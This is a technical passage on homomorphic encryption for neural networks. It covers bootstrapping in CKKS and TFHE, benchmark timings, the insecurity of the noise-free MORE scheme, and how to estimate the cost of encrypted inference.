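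The polynomial has to approximate the sine over every period in the range of the integer I. If a key has 65,536 coefficients and two thirds of them are nonzero, I typically has a magnitude of around 60 and can reach several hundred. If only 32 are nonzero, its magnitude can't exceed 32. Many implementations therefore switch to a sparse key just before raising the modulus and switch back afterwards.

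The implementation by Agulló-Domingo and colleagues uses an efficient method that evaluates a polynomial of degree 119 with 20 ciphertext multiplications, compared with 118 if the server computed each power in turn. The evaluation still uses seven levels, and the two moves between coefficients and slots use several more.

Bootstrapping takes 16 levels in each of Pirillo and Colombo's three training configurations, which leaves 8 of 24, 11 of 27 and 13 of 29 for training. Jayashankar and colleagues use 33 levels for bootstrapping and have 18 left, but their levels are much smaller because their primes have only 28 bits, compared with 49 in Pirillo and Colombo's smallest configuration. Bootstrapping takes about two thirds of the levels in both that configuration and Jayashankar and colleagues' design.

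Some recent methods don't use the polynomial. *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) turns each number x in the decryption equation into the complex number e^(2πix/q), which stays the same when x changes by a multiple of q. The sum in the equation becomes a product with one factor for each nonzero bit of the key. With 32 such bits, the product takes only five levels. Köstler and Guimarães note in *TUTTI* (2026) that this method loses its advantage over the conventional one at about 128 values. Their version handles more values by spreading the work over many processor cores.

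### Why the error stays, and what a second pass does

CKKS treats the accumulated error as part of the message. If a slot should hold 7 but earlier operations have turned it into 7.02, step 1 produces 3,007.02 and step 3 removes the 3,000. The result is 7.02, plus any error the refresh adds. BFV, BGV and TFHE can remove error by rounding to the nearest valid message, but CKKS can't because every number is a valid message. Bootstrapping in CKKS therefore restores levels, but the error keeps growing.

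This matters most in long computations such as training. Pirillo and Colombo compared the weights from encrypted training with those from the same training on unencrypted data. The number of matching bits dropped sharply at the first refresh and then levelled off, but the accuracy of the two networks stayed the same.

Iterative bootstrapping can remove most of the error that the refresh itself adds. Suppose a ciphertext holds 5.1234 and each refresh is accurate to about 0.01. The steps are:

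1. The server refreshes the ciphertext and gets 5.13.
2. It subtracts this from the original ciphertext, which leaves −0.0066, and multiplies by 100 to get −0.66.
3. It refreshes this second ciphertext and gets, for example, −0.65.
4. It divides by 100 and adds the result to 5.13, which gives 5.1235.

Refreshing a ciphertext twice, each time with a precision of two decimal places, has produced a result accurate to four. The refreshes don't correct digits that were already wrong in the original ciphertext, and a second pass roughly doubles the time. Pirillo and Colombo use two passes after every weight update, and bootstrapping takes up to 86% of each training step's time.

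### Refreshing and looking up a function at once

TFHE's table lookup during a refresh is called programmable or functional bootstrapping. The server scales the ciphertext down to the modulus 2N, so that b − a·s becomes one of 2N positions on a circle. It then writes a table of the function's values into the coefficients of a polynomial and rotates the polynomial by that position. The server can't see the position, so it works through the key one bit at a time, using each encrypted bit to select either the rotated or the unrotated polynomial. After the last step, the first coefficient is the encrypted table entry, which the server extracts as a new LWE ciphertext.

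Errors disappear because each table entry fills a block of neighbouring positions. With N = 2,048 and 16 possible messages, each entry fills 128 positions, so an error of up to about 64 positions in either direction doesn't change the result. Ku and colleagues give a bound for the new error that doesn't depend on the old one. The table covers only half the circle. On the other half, the rule Xᴺ = −1 reverses the sign of every entry, so most functions work only if one bit of the message space is left empty.

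Each extra bit of precision doubles the size of the lookup table and normally requires a larger ring. Ku and colleagues therefore compute weighted sums at high precision and reduce the precision just before the lookup.

CKKS has recently gained the same ability for whole ciphertexts. Instead of the sine, the server computes e^(2πix/q₀), which maps each of p possible messages to one of p points on the unit circle. It then evaluates a polynomial that gives the right table entry at each point. The polynomial is also flat at these points, so a small input error leads to a much smaller output error. Functional bootstrapping in CKKS therefore does remove accumulated error when the messages are small integers. A related method for real numbers evaluates smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues found that this took 8 to 26% longer than a plain refresh in their fastest setting.

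In *From LUT to Layer*, Saldanha, Horn and colleagues (2026) tested the lookup method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had one hidden layer of 30 or 100 neurons and used sign, Heaviside (a step from 0 to 1) or ReLU as the activation function. The comparison version used a standard CKKS refresh followed by a polynomial approximation of the activation. Inference took 65 to 100 seconds with functional bootstrapping, compared with 130 to 356 seconds without it, a speedup of 2 to 3.5 times. Functional bootstrapping used about 1.6 times as much memory, roughly 15 GB.

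The speed-up came from the linear layers, which the comparison version ran on ciphertexts with many more levels than they needed. A server can discard unneeded primes before a linear layer, so a better-tuned comparison version might be much closer in speed. The combined refresh and activation step was slower with functional bootstrapping, taking 48 to 54 seconds compared with 21 to 28 seconds without it.

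The lookup was more accurate than the polynomial for the 100-neuron Heaviside network (100% versus 48%) but less accurate for the 30-neuron ReLU network (78% versus 96%). With only 50 test images, each image counts for two percentage points.

### Measured times

Agulló-Domingo and colleagues timed both schemes on the same 36-core Xeon processor and Nvidia B200 graphics processor. The CKKS rows give times for plain refreshes of real numbers, and the TFHE rows give times for lookups of 4-bit values with the TFHE-rs library.

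| Scheme and hardware | N | Values refreshed | Precision | Levels left | Time per ciphertext | Time per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS, Xeon | 32,768 | 16,384 | 7.4 bits | 1 | 323 ms | 20 µs |
| CKKS, Xeon | 65,536 | 32,768 | 16.7 bits | 10 | 1,183 ms | 36 µs |
| CKKS, B200 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 7.4 bits | 1 | 5.1 ms | 0.31 µs |
| CKKS, B200 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 16.7 bits | 10 | 24 ms | 0.74 µs |
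| CKKS, B200 | 131,072 | 65,536 | 28.5 bits | 24 | 85 ms | 1.3 µs |
| TFHE, Xeon | – | 1 | 4 bits, exact | – | 8.1 ms | 8,100 µs |
| TFHE, B200 | – | 1 | 4 bits, exact | – | 1.0 ms | 1,000 µs |

TFHE returns a single value sooner, but CKKS takes far less time per value when its slots are full. Functional bootstrapping allows a more direct comparison because both schemes do the same job. On another graphics processor, the RTX PRO 6000, CKKS applied a 6-bit table to 32,768 values in 23 milliseconds, while TFHE-rs took 19 milliseconds for one value.

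Refresh times in other implementations range from milliseconds to tens of seconds. Köstler and Guimarães cite about 9 seconds for a conventional refresh of 32,768 values on one processor core and 1.09 seconds on 32 cores, so using 32 times as many cores makes the refresh only about eight times faster. *PP-STAT* (2025) measured 43.5 seconds with the Lattigo library at N = 65,536, about 221 times as long as a multiplication. Jayashankar and colleagues refresh a ciphertext with N = 65,536 in 14.5 milliseconds on a single B200 GPU, to about 20 bits of precision. Using eight B200s cuts this only to 7.5 milliseconds.

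Köstler and Guimarães's method narrows TFHE's lead in refreshing single values. It refreshes one CKKS value in 4.6 milliseconds on 32 threads, with 6.5 bits of precision and one level left. TFHE-rs took 7.3 milliseconds for a 4-bit value on the same machine, but it also applied a lookup table and returned an exact result.

A published bootstrapping time is hard to interpret without the precision and the number of levels left. In the table, the 5.1-millisecond refresh allows one multiplication before the next refresh, while the 85-millisecond refresh allows 24.

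### Deep parameters or frequent refreshes

The choice depends mainly on how many multiplications must be done in sequence. With 49-bit primes and three digits for key switching, the security limits in the previous section allow 25 levels at N = 65,536 and 52 at N = 131,072. Pirillo and Colombo's bootstrapping needs N = 65,536 anyway, so at this precision a job with up to 25 levels should run without bootstrapping. Beyond 52 levels, N would have to double again, past the range commonly used in deep learning, so the server should bootstrap. Training also needs bootstrapping, unless it stops after a few steps.

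Between 26 and 52 levels, either bootstrapping or a larger N can take less work. For example, a job with 40 multiplications in a row needs N = 131,072 without bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, the server can stay at N = 65,536 with 24 levels. It uses all 24, refreshes the ciphertext, uses the eight levels that this restores, then refreshes again for the last eight multiplications.

The table's estimates use the transform counts from the previous section and PP-STAT's ratio of 221 multiplications per refresh. The unit is one multiplication of two fresh ciphertexts at N = 65,536, including key switching and rescaling.

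| Multiplications or rotations at each level | No refresh, N = 131,072 | Two refreshes, N = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 460 |
| 7 | 550 | 570 |
| 20 | 1,580 | 810 |

With one operation at each level, refreshes account for most of the work when bootstrapping, and deep parameters, with their larger ring, take much less work. The two approaches break even, taking equal work, at about seven operations per level, and at 20 the larger ring takes twice as much. The break-even point depends on the implementation, and would fall to about two operations per level if a refresh took only 50 multiplications. But the larger ring has twice as many slots, and a job that can fill them all breaks even at about 21.

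When a job has to bootstrap, a larger ring often uses the hardware better. The bootstrapping time on the B200, divided by the number of values and the levels left, is 0.31 microseconds for N = 32,768, 0.074 for N = 65,536 and 0.054 for N = 131,072. Precision also improves with ring size, but every operation between refreshes takes longer. Small rings with frequent refreshes suit jobs that need one quick answer or have few numbers to process. With either approach, refreshing helps most where the computation holds the fewest ciphertexts, for example after a layer with few outputs.

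### How failures show

A polynomial approximation is accurate only within a fixed range and can be badly wrong outside it. For example, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 is within 0.0002 of the sine at x = 1, but at x = 10 it gives 677 instead of −0.54. If the value of I falls outside the range that the bootstrapping polynomial covers, the slot decrypts to nonsense. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues choose parameters that keep the probability of this failure below 2⁻¹²⁸. Switching to a denser key without widening the range makes the failure much more likely.

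A message that is too large for q₀ produces a less obvious error, because the result still looks like an ordinary number. In the example with q₀ = 1,000, a message of 300 comes out as 151 and a message of 600 as −94. In the original order of the four steps, the sine acts on the coefficients of the message polynomial. Each coefficient affects every slot, so one coefficient outside the range can corrupt the whole ciphertext.

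The same can happen with polynomial activation functions. In the tests of Saldanha and colleagues, the polynomial version of the 100-neuron sign network was 58% accurate, compared with 82% for the unencrypted network. They suggest that a wider layer produces larger sums, which drift outside the approximation's range. The server can't detect this because it can't read the values. The owner or the model's developer should first run the network on unencrypted sample data, record the largest value entering each refresh and each activation, and choose ranges with a margin above it.

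## Whether a scheme without a public key would be faster

Large rings and bootstrapping are both used to control noise, and neither involves a public key. Some papers on encrypted machine learning still attribute the slowness to public-key cryptography. *Chem*, which presents a way to speed up encryption for machine learning, describes Paillier's scheme as orders of magnitude slower than Symmetria, a secret-key scheme, because asymmetric encryption requires slow arithmetic. *HHEML* (2025) makes a similar point about RSA and elliptic curves to explain why designers combine symmetric ciphers with homomorphic encryption. Other papers propose schemes with no public key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme with Symmetric Keys* (2013), for example, proposes a matrix-based scheme and calls it "computationally light".

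In ordinary encryption, secret-key ciphers such as AES are far faster than public-key ones such as RSA, so most internet protocols use public-key cryptography only to agree on a secret key and then encrypt the data with a cipher like AES. A secret key can also make encrypted addition very fast. Suppose the owner encrypts m₁ as m₁ + k₁ and m₂ as m₂ + k₂, modulo some large number, where k₁ and k₂ are fresh random-looking numbers derived from the secret key. The server adds the two ciphertexts, and the owner subtracts k₁ + k₂ from the result to recover m₁ + m₂. The server's work is a single addition, compared with 8,256 word multiplications in Paillier.

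The trick doesn't work for a neural network. To decrypt a weighted sum, the owner has to compute and subtract w₁k₁ + w₂k₂, which takes as many multiplications as the server performed and requires knowing the weights. The product of two ciphertexts contains m₁k₂ + m₂k₁, which the owner can't subtract without already knowing the messages. The scheme is fast because it leaves the computation to the owner, so it fails Gentry's compactness requirement.

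### The main schemes with a secret key

CKKS, BFV, BGV and TFHE all have a secret-key form, like the one in the earlier LWE example. To let other people encrypt, the owner of an RLWE key publishes one encryption of zero, (a, b) with b = a·s + e. A sender picks a small random polynomial u and small errors e₁ and e₂, and sends the pair

(a·u + e₁, b·u + e₂ + Δm).

The owner decrypts it in the usual way and gets Δm plus the error e·u + e₂ − e₁·s.

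The server receives two polynomials in the same format whether the client encrypts with a public key or a secret key. It then does the same additions, multiplications, key switches and refreshes, using the same evaluation keys. The ring can't be smaller either, because an attacker who collects secret-key ciphertexts has to solve the same RLWE problem.

The secret-key form makes encryption faster and the upload smaller, before the server starts computing. Encryption takes one large polynomial multiplication instead of two. The upload shrinks because the owner can replace a, the random part of the ciphertext, with a short seed from which the server regenerates it. This halves a 19 MB CKKS ciphertext. For TFHE, it cuts each ciphertext from 842 words to one, so 32,768 numbers take 262 KB plus a seed instead of 221 MB. The ciphertexts return to full size once the server expands them.

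Encrypting without a public key also produces a smaller fresh error. At N = 65,536, with the usual error and key distributions, public-key encryption makes this error about 300 times larger, which uses up roughly eight bits. Saving those bits would hardly benefit a computation with 24 levels, because they amount to about a sixth of one 49-bit level.

The drawback of a scheme without a public key is that everyone who can encrypt can also decrypt. *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes several data providers who encrypt under one public key. If three hospitals shared a secret key instead, each could read the others' records.

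Slow encryption can still be a problem for the data owner. In *Chem*'s test, encrypting 100 images from MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, took 549 seconds with Microsoft's SEAL library. Each image has 784 pixels, so this is about 7 milliseconds per pixel. *Chem*'s protocol encrypts numbers one at a time and saves 48 to 89% of the time on input data by adding up stored ciphertexts instead of making new ones. Packing many numbers into each ciphertext could save much more, since even the smallest CKKS ciphertext in the earlier table has room for two images. Neither method changes the type of key. Training also reuses each image many times after the owner has encrypted it once.

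*A Survey on Transciphering and Symmetric Ciphers for Homomorphic Encryption* (Thakur, Karmakar and colleagues) discusses another remedy for clients with little bandwidth or memory. In transciphering, the client encrypts the data with a compact symmetric cipher, and the server converts the result into homomorphic ciphertexts by running that cipher's decryption under homomorphic encryption. This shifts work from the client to the server.

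### Turning a secret-key scheme into a public-key one

Rothblum (2011), in *Homomorphic Encryption*, proved that a secret-key scheme with enough homomorphic capability can be turned into a public-key scheme. The scheme has to meet two conditions:

- It is semantically secure even against an attacker who sees many ciphertexts.
- It can add encrypted bits modulo 2, and the length of the resulting ciphertext doesn't depend on how many bits the server added.

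The owner picks a random string of bits and publishes it along with an encryption of each bit. Suppose the string is 1011. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a random set of positions whose bits add up to 1 modulo 2, such as the first two, and homomorphically adds the ciphertexts at those positions. The owner decrypts the sum with the original secret key.

The string is public, so the sender's choice of positions has to stay hidden. Under semantic security, an attacker can't distinguish the published ciphertexts from encryptions of zeros. A sum of encrypted zeros could reveal information only about the chosen positions, and it is too short to reveal enough about them, because the string has four times as many bits as the longest output ciphertext. The addition trick above would fail here because the owner has to know which random numbers to subtract, so each ciphertext would have to list the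 chosen positions.

Rothblum's conversion leaves evaluation and decryption unchanged. It uses one round of evaluation, so a secret-key scheme that allows i + 1 successive rounds gives a public-key scheme that allows i. For outputs the size of a TFHE ciphertext, the generic public key would contain about 216,000 encrypted bits and take up 1.45 GB. RLWE schemes need only a single encryption of zero as the public key.

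Dropping the public key can't by itself make the server faster, because Rothblum's conversion would turn any secret-key scheme that met both conditions into a public-key scheme with equally fast evaluation. A scheme that is fast only in secret-key form must therefore break one of the conditions, and the best-known example in deep learning isn't semantically secure.

### MORE, a scheme without noise

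Kipnis and Hibshoosh (2012), in *Efficient Methods for Practical Fully Homomorphic Symmetric-key Encrypton, Randomization and Verification*, presented a scheme called MORE (Matrix Operation for Randomization or Encryption). The secret key is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix S. To encrypt m, the owner draws a random number r and computes

C = S · diag(m, r) · S⁻¹,

where diag(m, r) is the matrix with m and r on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, the S⁻¹ of the first cancels the S of the second, which leaves S · diag(m₁m₂, r₁r₂) · S⁻¹. Addition works too, and inverting a matrix allows division. The results are exact, so there is no noise, no limit on depth and no bootstrapping.

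The original scheme works modulo N, a product of two large primes as in RSA. Kipnis and Hibshoosh count six large multiplications per encrypted product. With a 2,048-bit N, this comes to about 12,500 word multiplications, not much less than the 16,000 per number in CKKS when all slots are in use. The main saving is that the server never has to refresh a ciphertext.

Vizitiu, Niƫă and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Deep Neural Networks over Homomorphic Encrypted Medical Data*, replaced the modular integers with ordinary floating-point numbers. One encrypted product then takes eight multiplications and four additions. They chose MORE because it has no noise and can handle real numbers directly, not because it lacks a public key. They trained networks for three tasks on eight threads of a Xeon processor:

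| Task | Layers | Result | One pass through the training data, encrypted / unencrypted | Training slowdown | Inference slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 98.2% accuracy | 445 s / 13 s | 34× | 38× |
| Telling left from right coronary arteries in X-rays | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 96.2% accuracy | 1,075 s / 34 s | 31× | 33× |
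| Estimating the parameters of a blood circulation model | 4 fully connected | correlations of 0.987 or higher | 0.66 s / 0.021 s | 31× | 17× |

The encrypted and unencrypted networks were equally accurate, and their weights matched to machine precision. Training for 100 passes through the data took about 12 hours for the digits and 30 hours for the X-rays. Vizitiu and colleagues measured a slowdown of between 17 and 38 times, though they describe it as up to one order of magnitude.

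Training slowed down by about the same factor as inference. In MORE, unlike in CKKS, a thousand multiplications in a row take no longer than a thousand separate ones. This supports the view that noise, more than the arithmetic of the backward pass, makes training under secure schemes so much slower than inference.

### Reading a MORE ciphertext without the key

Let S = [[1, 2], [1, 3]], m = 5 and r = 9. The ciphertext is

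C = [[−3, 8], [−12, 17]].

An eigenvalue of a matrix C is a number λ for which Cv = λv for some nonzero vector v, called an eigenvector. Anyone can find the eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix from its trace (the sum of the diagonal, here 14) and its determinant (here 45). Here they are the solutions of λ² − 14λ + 45 = 0, so m and r are 5 and 9.

Vizitiu and colleagues acknowledge that the message is always an eigenvalue of the ciphertext, and suggest choosing an r that looks like a plausible message. However, all ciphertexts made with the same key have the same eigenvectors, the columns of S. Multiplying C by the first column, (1, 1), gives (5, 5). If the owner encrypts 2 with r = 7, the ciphertext is [[−8, 10], [−15, 17]], and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (2, 2). An attacker can therefore compute the two eigenvectors from one ciphertext, try both on the whole dataset, and see which one produces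 recognisable images instead of random numbers.

With the MNIST digits, the attacker doesn't need to compare the two. *Chem* reports that about 82% of the pixel values are zero. An encryption of zero has determinant zero, and the vector it maps to zero is the eigenvector that decrypts all the other ciphertexts.

In one of the methods that Vizitiu and colleagues describe for activation functions, the server computes the matrix's two eigenvalues, applies the function to each and reassembles the matrix. They also fixed the number of training passes in advance because the loss was encrypted, but the server could have read the loss in the same way as the pixels.

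### Attacks on the modular version

Solving the quadratic equation modulo N is generally as hard as factoring N, so an attacker can't immediately find the eigenvalues. The original security proof relies on this. But Vizár and Vaudenay point out in *Cryptanalysis of Enhanced MORE* that the proof only covers attackers who see nothing but ciphertexts of independent, uniformly random messages. Pixels, medical measurements and network weights are neither independent nor uniformly random.

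An attacker can easily check a guess, even modulo N. Substituting 5 for λ in the equation above gives zero, which confirms that 5 is one of the two eigenvalues. A pixel has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can try them all. The same check means the scheme isn't semantically secure. In an earlier paper, *Cryptanalysis of Chosen Symmetric Homomorphic Schemes*, Vizár and Vaudenay note that a theorem by Coppersmith lets an attacker find any message smaller than roughly √N without guessing. For a 2,048-bit N, that includes numbers of about 1,000 bits, far larger than any in a neural network.

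The same paper shows how to recover a vector that decrypts everything from a known relation between messages, even if the messages are unknown. The simplest relation is equality. Suppose the owner encrypts 5 again, this time with r = 7, which gives [[1, 4], [−6, 11]]. Subtracting this from C gives [[−4, 4], [−6, 6]], an encryption of zero. The attacker solves a linear equation, which is easy modulo N, and finds that this matrix maps the vector (1, 1) to zero. If the calculation fails, it reveals a factor of N, which also breaks the scheme.

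*Cryptanalysis of the MORE symmetric key fully homomorphic encryption scheme* (Tsaban and Lifshitz, 2014) shows that any two ciphertexts reveal a linear relation between their messages. For example, the encryption of 2 above equals 1.25 times C minus 4.25 times the identity matrix, so the messages satisfy m₂ = 1.25m₁ − 4.25. An attacker who knows that m₁ is 5 can compute m₂, and can decrypt every other ciphertext in the same way.

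Attempts to repair the scheme haven't worked. Enhanced MORE added secret permutations and specially structured key matrices. Vizár and Vaudenay found that this structure reveals differences between eigenvalues, and that a single ciphertext is usually enough to recover the messages, even random ones. They also broke a variant with 4 × 4 matrices.

### The limits of linear decryption

MORE has a deeper weakness, which larger matrices can't fix. With the key above, decryption amounts to computing 3c₁₁ + 3c₁₂ − 2c₂₁ − 2c₂₂ from the four entries of the ciphertext. For C this gives −9 + 24 + 24 − 34 = 5. An attacker who has enough ciphertexts of known messages can solve for the coefficients, just as an attacker could solve for the key in the LWE example if there were no error.

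In *When Homomorphism Becomes a Liability*, Brakerski (2013) proved two general results about this kind of weakness. Both assume an attacker who can obtain encryptions of known messages. The proofs are for public-key schemes, but Brakerski notes that they extend easily to symmetric ones.

The first result is about schemes with linear decryption, which recover the message by multiplying each of the n ciphertext entries by a secret number and adding the results, with arithmetic in a field. Such a scheme is insecure, whether or not it is homomorphic, if its probability of decrypting incorrectly is below α/n, for a certain constant α. The attacker collects about 10n ciphertexts of known messages. With a probability of at least 90%, the next ciphertext is a linear combination of these, and the same combination of the known messages gives the hidden message.

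The second result covers schemes with frequent decryption errors, and it does depend on homomorphism. It assumes that the error probability is below ½ − ε and that decryption is weakly learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples to predict the output of decryption noticeably better than chance. Such a scheme is insecure if it can correctly compute the majority vote of somewhat more than log n/ε² ciphertexts even when some of them decrypt incorrectly.

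An attacker can use a majority vote to remove the errors. If 40% of ciphertexts decrypt incorrectly, the attacker can encrypt the same bit 101 times and have the scheme compute the majority, which is wrong only about 2% of the time. Decryption is then as easy to learn from the resulting ciphertexts as in a scheme with few errors.

Neither result applies to LWE-based schemes. Their decryption starts with a linear step, b − a·s, but noise makes the answer slightly wrong for almost every ciphertext, far more than half of them. The rounding that removes the noise isn't linear. In schemes based on learning parity with noise (LPN), a related problem on bits, most equations are exactly right and the rest are completely wrong. Brakerski's second result therefore shows that the known LPN schemes can't become fully homomorphic in their usual form, but it doesn't rule out other constructions from LPN.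 *Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption from Linear Homomorphism and Sparse LPN* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents one that uses a sparse form of the problem and a second assumption. It supports a limited number of multiplications, followed by many additions.

A scheme can have noise and still be insecure. Xie (2024), in *Available but Invisible*, trained a network on MNIST images encrypted with Zhou and Wornell's noisy integer-vector scheme and reached 89.05% accuracy. *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, by Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay, describes three attacks on that scheme, one of which recovers the key if the attacker can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

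None of these results proves that secure homomorphic encryption has to be slow. A noise-free scheme whose decryption function is hard to learn might exist. But the main schemes in use all rely on noise. They are slow because the server has to control the noise and compute with the large rings and moduli that security then requires, and removing the public key would not reduce that work.

### When a weak scheme might be enough

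Kipnis and Hibshoosh designed MORE for random data modulo N, such as the values in some cryptographic calculations. In one of their applications, a cheap security chip offloads heavy arithmetic to an untrusted server. Their proof applies if the messages are random and independent and the attacker sees only ciphertexts.

Vizitiu and colleagues concede that their version is less secure than standard schemes, but defend it for cases in which the key never leaves the owner, such as when a patient uploads encrypted data to a service that calculates a personal risk score. Keeping the key private prevents the attack they discuss, in which an attacker collects matching pairs of messages and ciphertexts, but it doesn't prevent anyone from computing eigenvalues. Floating-point MORE may stop an employee from reading a record by accident, but it doesn't protect the data from a server operator who wants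 to read them. A patient who trusts the operator not to try could upload the data over an ordinary encrypted connection, let the server compute on them unencrypted, and avoid a roughly 30-fold slowdown.

Published figures for such schemes don't belong in a comparison with those for CKKS or TFHE. Signs of such a scheme include fully encrypted training that is less than a hundred times slower than unencrypted training, a server that can divide or compare encrypted numbers directly, and no stated security level in bits. Comparing encrypted numbers directly is especially suspicious, because a server that can see whether a hidden number is larger than a number of its choice can find the hidden number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

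## Estimating the cost of encrypted inference

The depth of inference stops growing at the network's last layer, so a developer can estimate the cost before writing any code. The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide who may see the weights. This determines how many multiplications involve two ciphertexts.
2. Replace each activation function with a polynomial or, in schemes that have them, a lookup table.
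3. Lay out the inputs and weights in slots, and count the multiplications and rotations.
4. Count the levels, and choose the modulus and N to match.
5. If the levels run out, place refreshes where the computation holds the fewest ciphertexts.
6. Multiply the number of operations at each level by the work that each one takes, and add up the results.

### A small network with a square activation

A network that recognises handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then 64 neurons that square their weighted sums, and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Without encryption, classifying one image takes 784 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 10 = 50,880 multiplications. CryptoNets, an early encrypted network from 2016, also used squares, the simplest nonlinear function that a homomorphic scheme can compute.

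The customer encrypts the image, and the server can read the weights. Each set of weights uses one level and the squaring uses another, so the network needs three. With a 36-bit scale, this requires three 36-bit primes, a 46-bit prime that remains at the end, and another 46-bit prime for key switching. The primes total 200 bits, which is below the limit of 214 for N = 8,192. This N gives 4,096 slots, which the customer fills with four copies of the image, each padded to 1,024 numbers, so that rotations wrap around correctly.

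The simplest way to apply the weights is one neuron at a time. The server multiplies the image by each neuron's weights and adds up the 1,024 slots with ten rotations, so 64 neurons take 640 rotations. Arranging the weights by diagonals avoids most of them. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) can be applied to the input (5, 6) with one rotation. The main diagonal is (1, 4), and multiplying it by the input slot by slot gives (5, 24). The other diagonal is (2, 3), and multiplying it by the rotated input, (6, 5), gives (12, 15). The two results add up to (17, 39), which is the correct product.

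The 64 × 1,024 matrix has 64 such diagonals, each 1,024 entries long. The server needs the image rotated by every distance from 1 to 63, and then four more rotations to add up the 16 partial sums for each neuron. The baby-step giant-step method reduces the 63 rotations to 14. The server rotates the image by 1 to 7 and reuses these seven versions and the original for every group of eight diagonals. It then rotates each group's sum by a multiple of eight. It stores each group's weights rotated the opposite way to compensate for this last rotation.

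The table applies the counting method used earlier for single operations, with the number of primes that remain at each stage.

| Stage | Multiplications | Rotations | Levels | Word multiplications (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 64 by plaintext | 18 | 1 | 123 million |
| Squaring | 1 between ciphertexts | 0 | 1 | 6 million |
| Second layer | 16 by plaintext | 8 | 1 | 20 million |

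The total is about 149 million word multiplications, 2,900 times as many multiplications as without encryption. Rotations account for 85% of the total, even with the diagonal layout. *PP-STAT*'s timings, cited in the discussion of bootstrapping, correspond to about 3 billion word multiplications per second, so this network would take around 0.05 seconds. Less optimised software could easily take several times longer. The customer also has to upload about 50 MB of evaluation keys once, mostly for the 19 rotation distances.

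If the weights are encrypted too, all 80 products need key switching and the total rises to about 620 million. The server can avoid most of this increase with lazy relinearisation, one of the techniques that Lim and colleagues list. The server adds up the three-part products first and switches each sum once. That takes 12 key switches instead of 80 and reduces the total to about 225 million, about 1.5 times the total with readable weights.

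Each further layer with squares requires two more levels, so the 25 levels available at N = 65,536 without bootstrapping are enough for 12 such layers.

### Polynomials and their ranges

Squaring works badly as an activation function in deep networks. If the weights leave values unchanged, five squarings turn 1.5 into about 431,000 and shrink 0.5 to less than a billionth. A developer who wants to run an existing network usually has to approximate the network's original activation functions, and each approximation, like the one in bootstrapping, is accurate only over a limited range.

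ReLU shows the problem. The table compares it with two quadratic polynomials, each the least-squares fit for the range in its heading.

| Input | ReLU | Fitted to −4 to 4 | Fitted to −40 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 167.9 | 2.5 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 5.94 |
| 40 | 40 | 207.9 | 42.5 |

The first polynomial is off by at most 0.38 inside its range, but it turns an input of −40 into 168 instead of zero. The next layer would spread that error to every neuron. The second polynomial can handle an input of −40, but its error near zero is ten times as large. Matching the first polynomial's accuracy over the wider range requires about ten times the degree, which adds three or four levels and roughly triples the number of multiplications.

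Large language models make this worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. These large values lower the precision of bootstrapping and force the developer to use polynomials of higher degree. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* lists them among the main difficulties in running the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2.

The developer can avoid the problem by retraining the network, either using a low-degree polynomial from the start or penalising large values during training so that they stay in range. Retraining requires training data and enough computing power, and the resulting model differs somewhat from the original.

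### Small models and image recognition

HEIR, a compiler from Google, takes a trained network and generates a program that runs it on encrypted data. Kun gives times for four models on a single processor thread:

| Model | Type | Encrypted inference |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | three layers, sigmoid activations | 2 seconds |
| Network anomaly | several autoencoders | 30 seconds |
| Criteo | recommender adapted for HE | 5 minutes |
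| Hotword | ten-layer convolutional network | 20 minutes |

The three larger models need 60 to 90 GiB of memory. The fraud detector's first layer takes 1.2 of the 2 seconds, which fits the worked example, where the layer with the most weights requires most of the computation. Encryption takes 19 milliseconds and decryption half a millisecond. The server also spends 0.6 seconds preparing the weights, but only once for each model. The result loses about two bits of precision compared with the unencrypted network. Compiler settings can reduce that loss, but they make the computation slower, and Kun notes that choosing them still requires expertise in homomorphic encryption.

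Images are harder because a convolutional network applies its activation function at every position in the image. *DCT-CryptoNets* (Roy and Roy, 2025) counts 2.31 million ReLUs for one 224 × 224 pixel image in ResNet-18, a standard network with 11 million parameters. Without encryption, these take almost no time. But in an earlier CKKS system that the paper cites, ReLU took about 33% of the time for 32 × 32 pixel images, and bootstrapping took another 32%.

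Roy and Roy use TFHE's table lookups for ReLU, and train the network with low-precision weights and activations to suit the lookups. They also reduce the number of positions by applying the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files already use, before encryption. The transform converts the image from pixels into frequencies and arranges them on a 56 × 56 grid. The highest frequencies can be left out because they matter little for recognition. Having fewer positions cuts the number of ReLUs to 1.51 million and the number of programmable bootstraps from 22.4 million to about 15.5 million.

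One ImageNet picture then takes 2.5 hours on 96 processor threads. Roy and Roy estimate that SHE, the only earlier published system that could process such images with the whole network encrypted, would take 12.5 hours on the same hardware. Dividing the total thread time by the 15.5 million bootstraps gives about 56 milliseconds per bootstrap, including the rest of the network's work. The number of bootstraps is therefore a good first guide to the running time of a TFHE network. Larger images quickly become impractical, because doubling the width and height of the picture raises the count for the ordinary ResNet-18 from 22.4 million to 89.3 million.

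### What transformers add

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its transformer layers then process these lists in two ways. A feed-forward part applies weight matrices and an activation function to each token separately. The attention part lets tokens draw on each other. It computes three matrices from the tokens, called queries Q, keys K and values V, and combines them as

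softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

where d is the length of each key.

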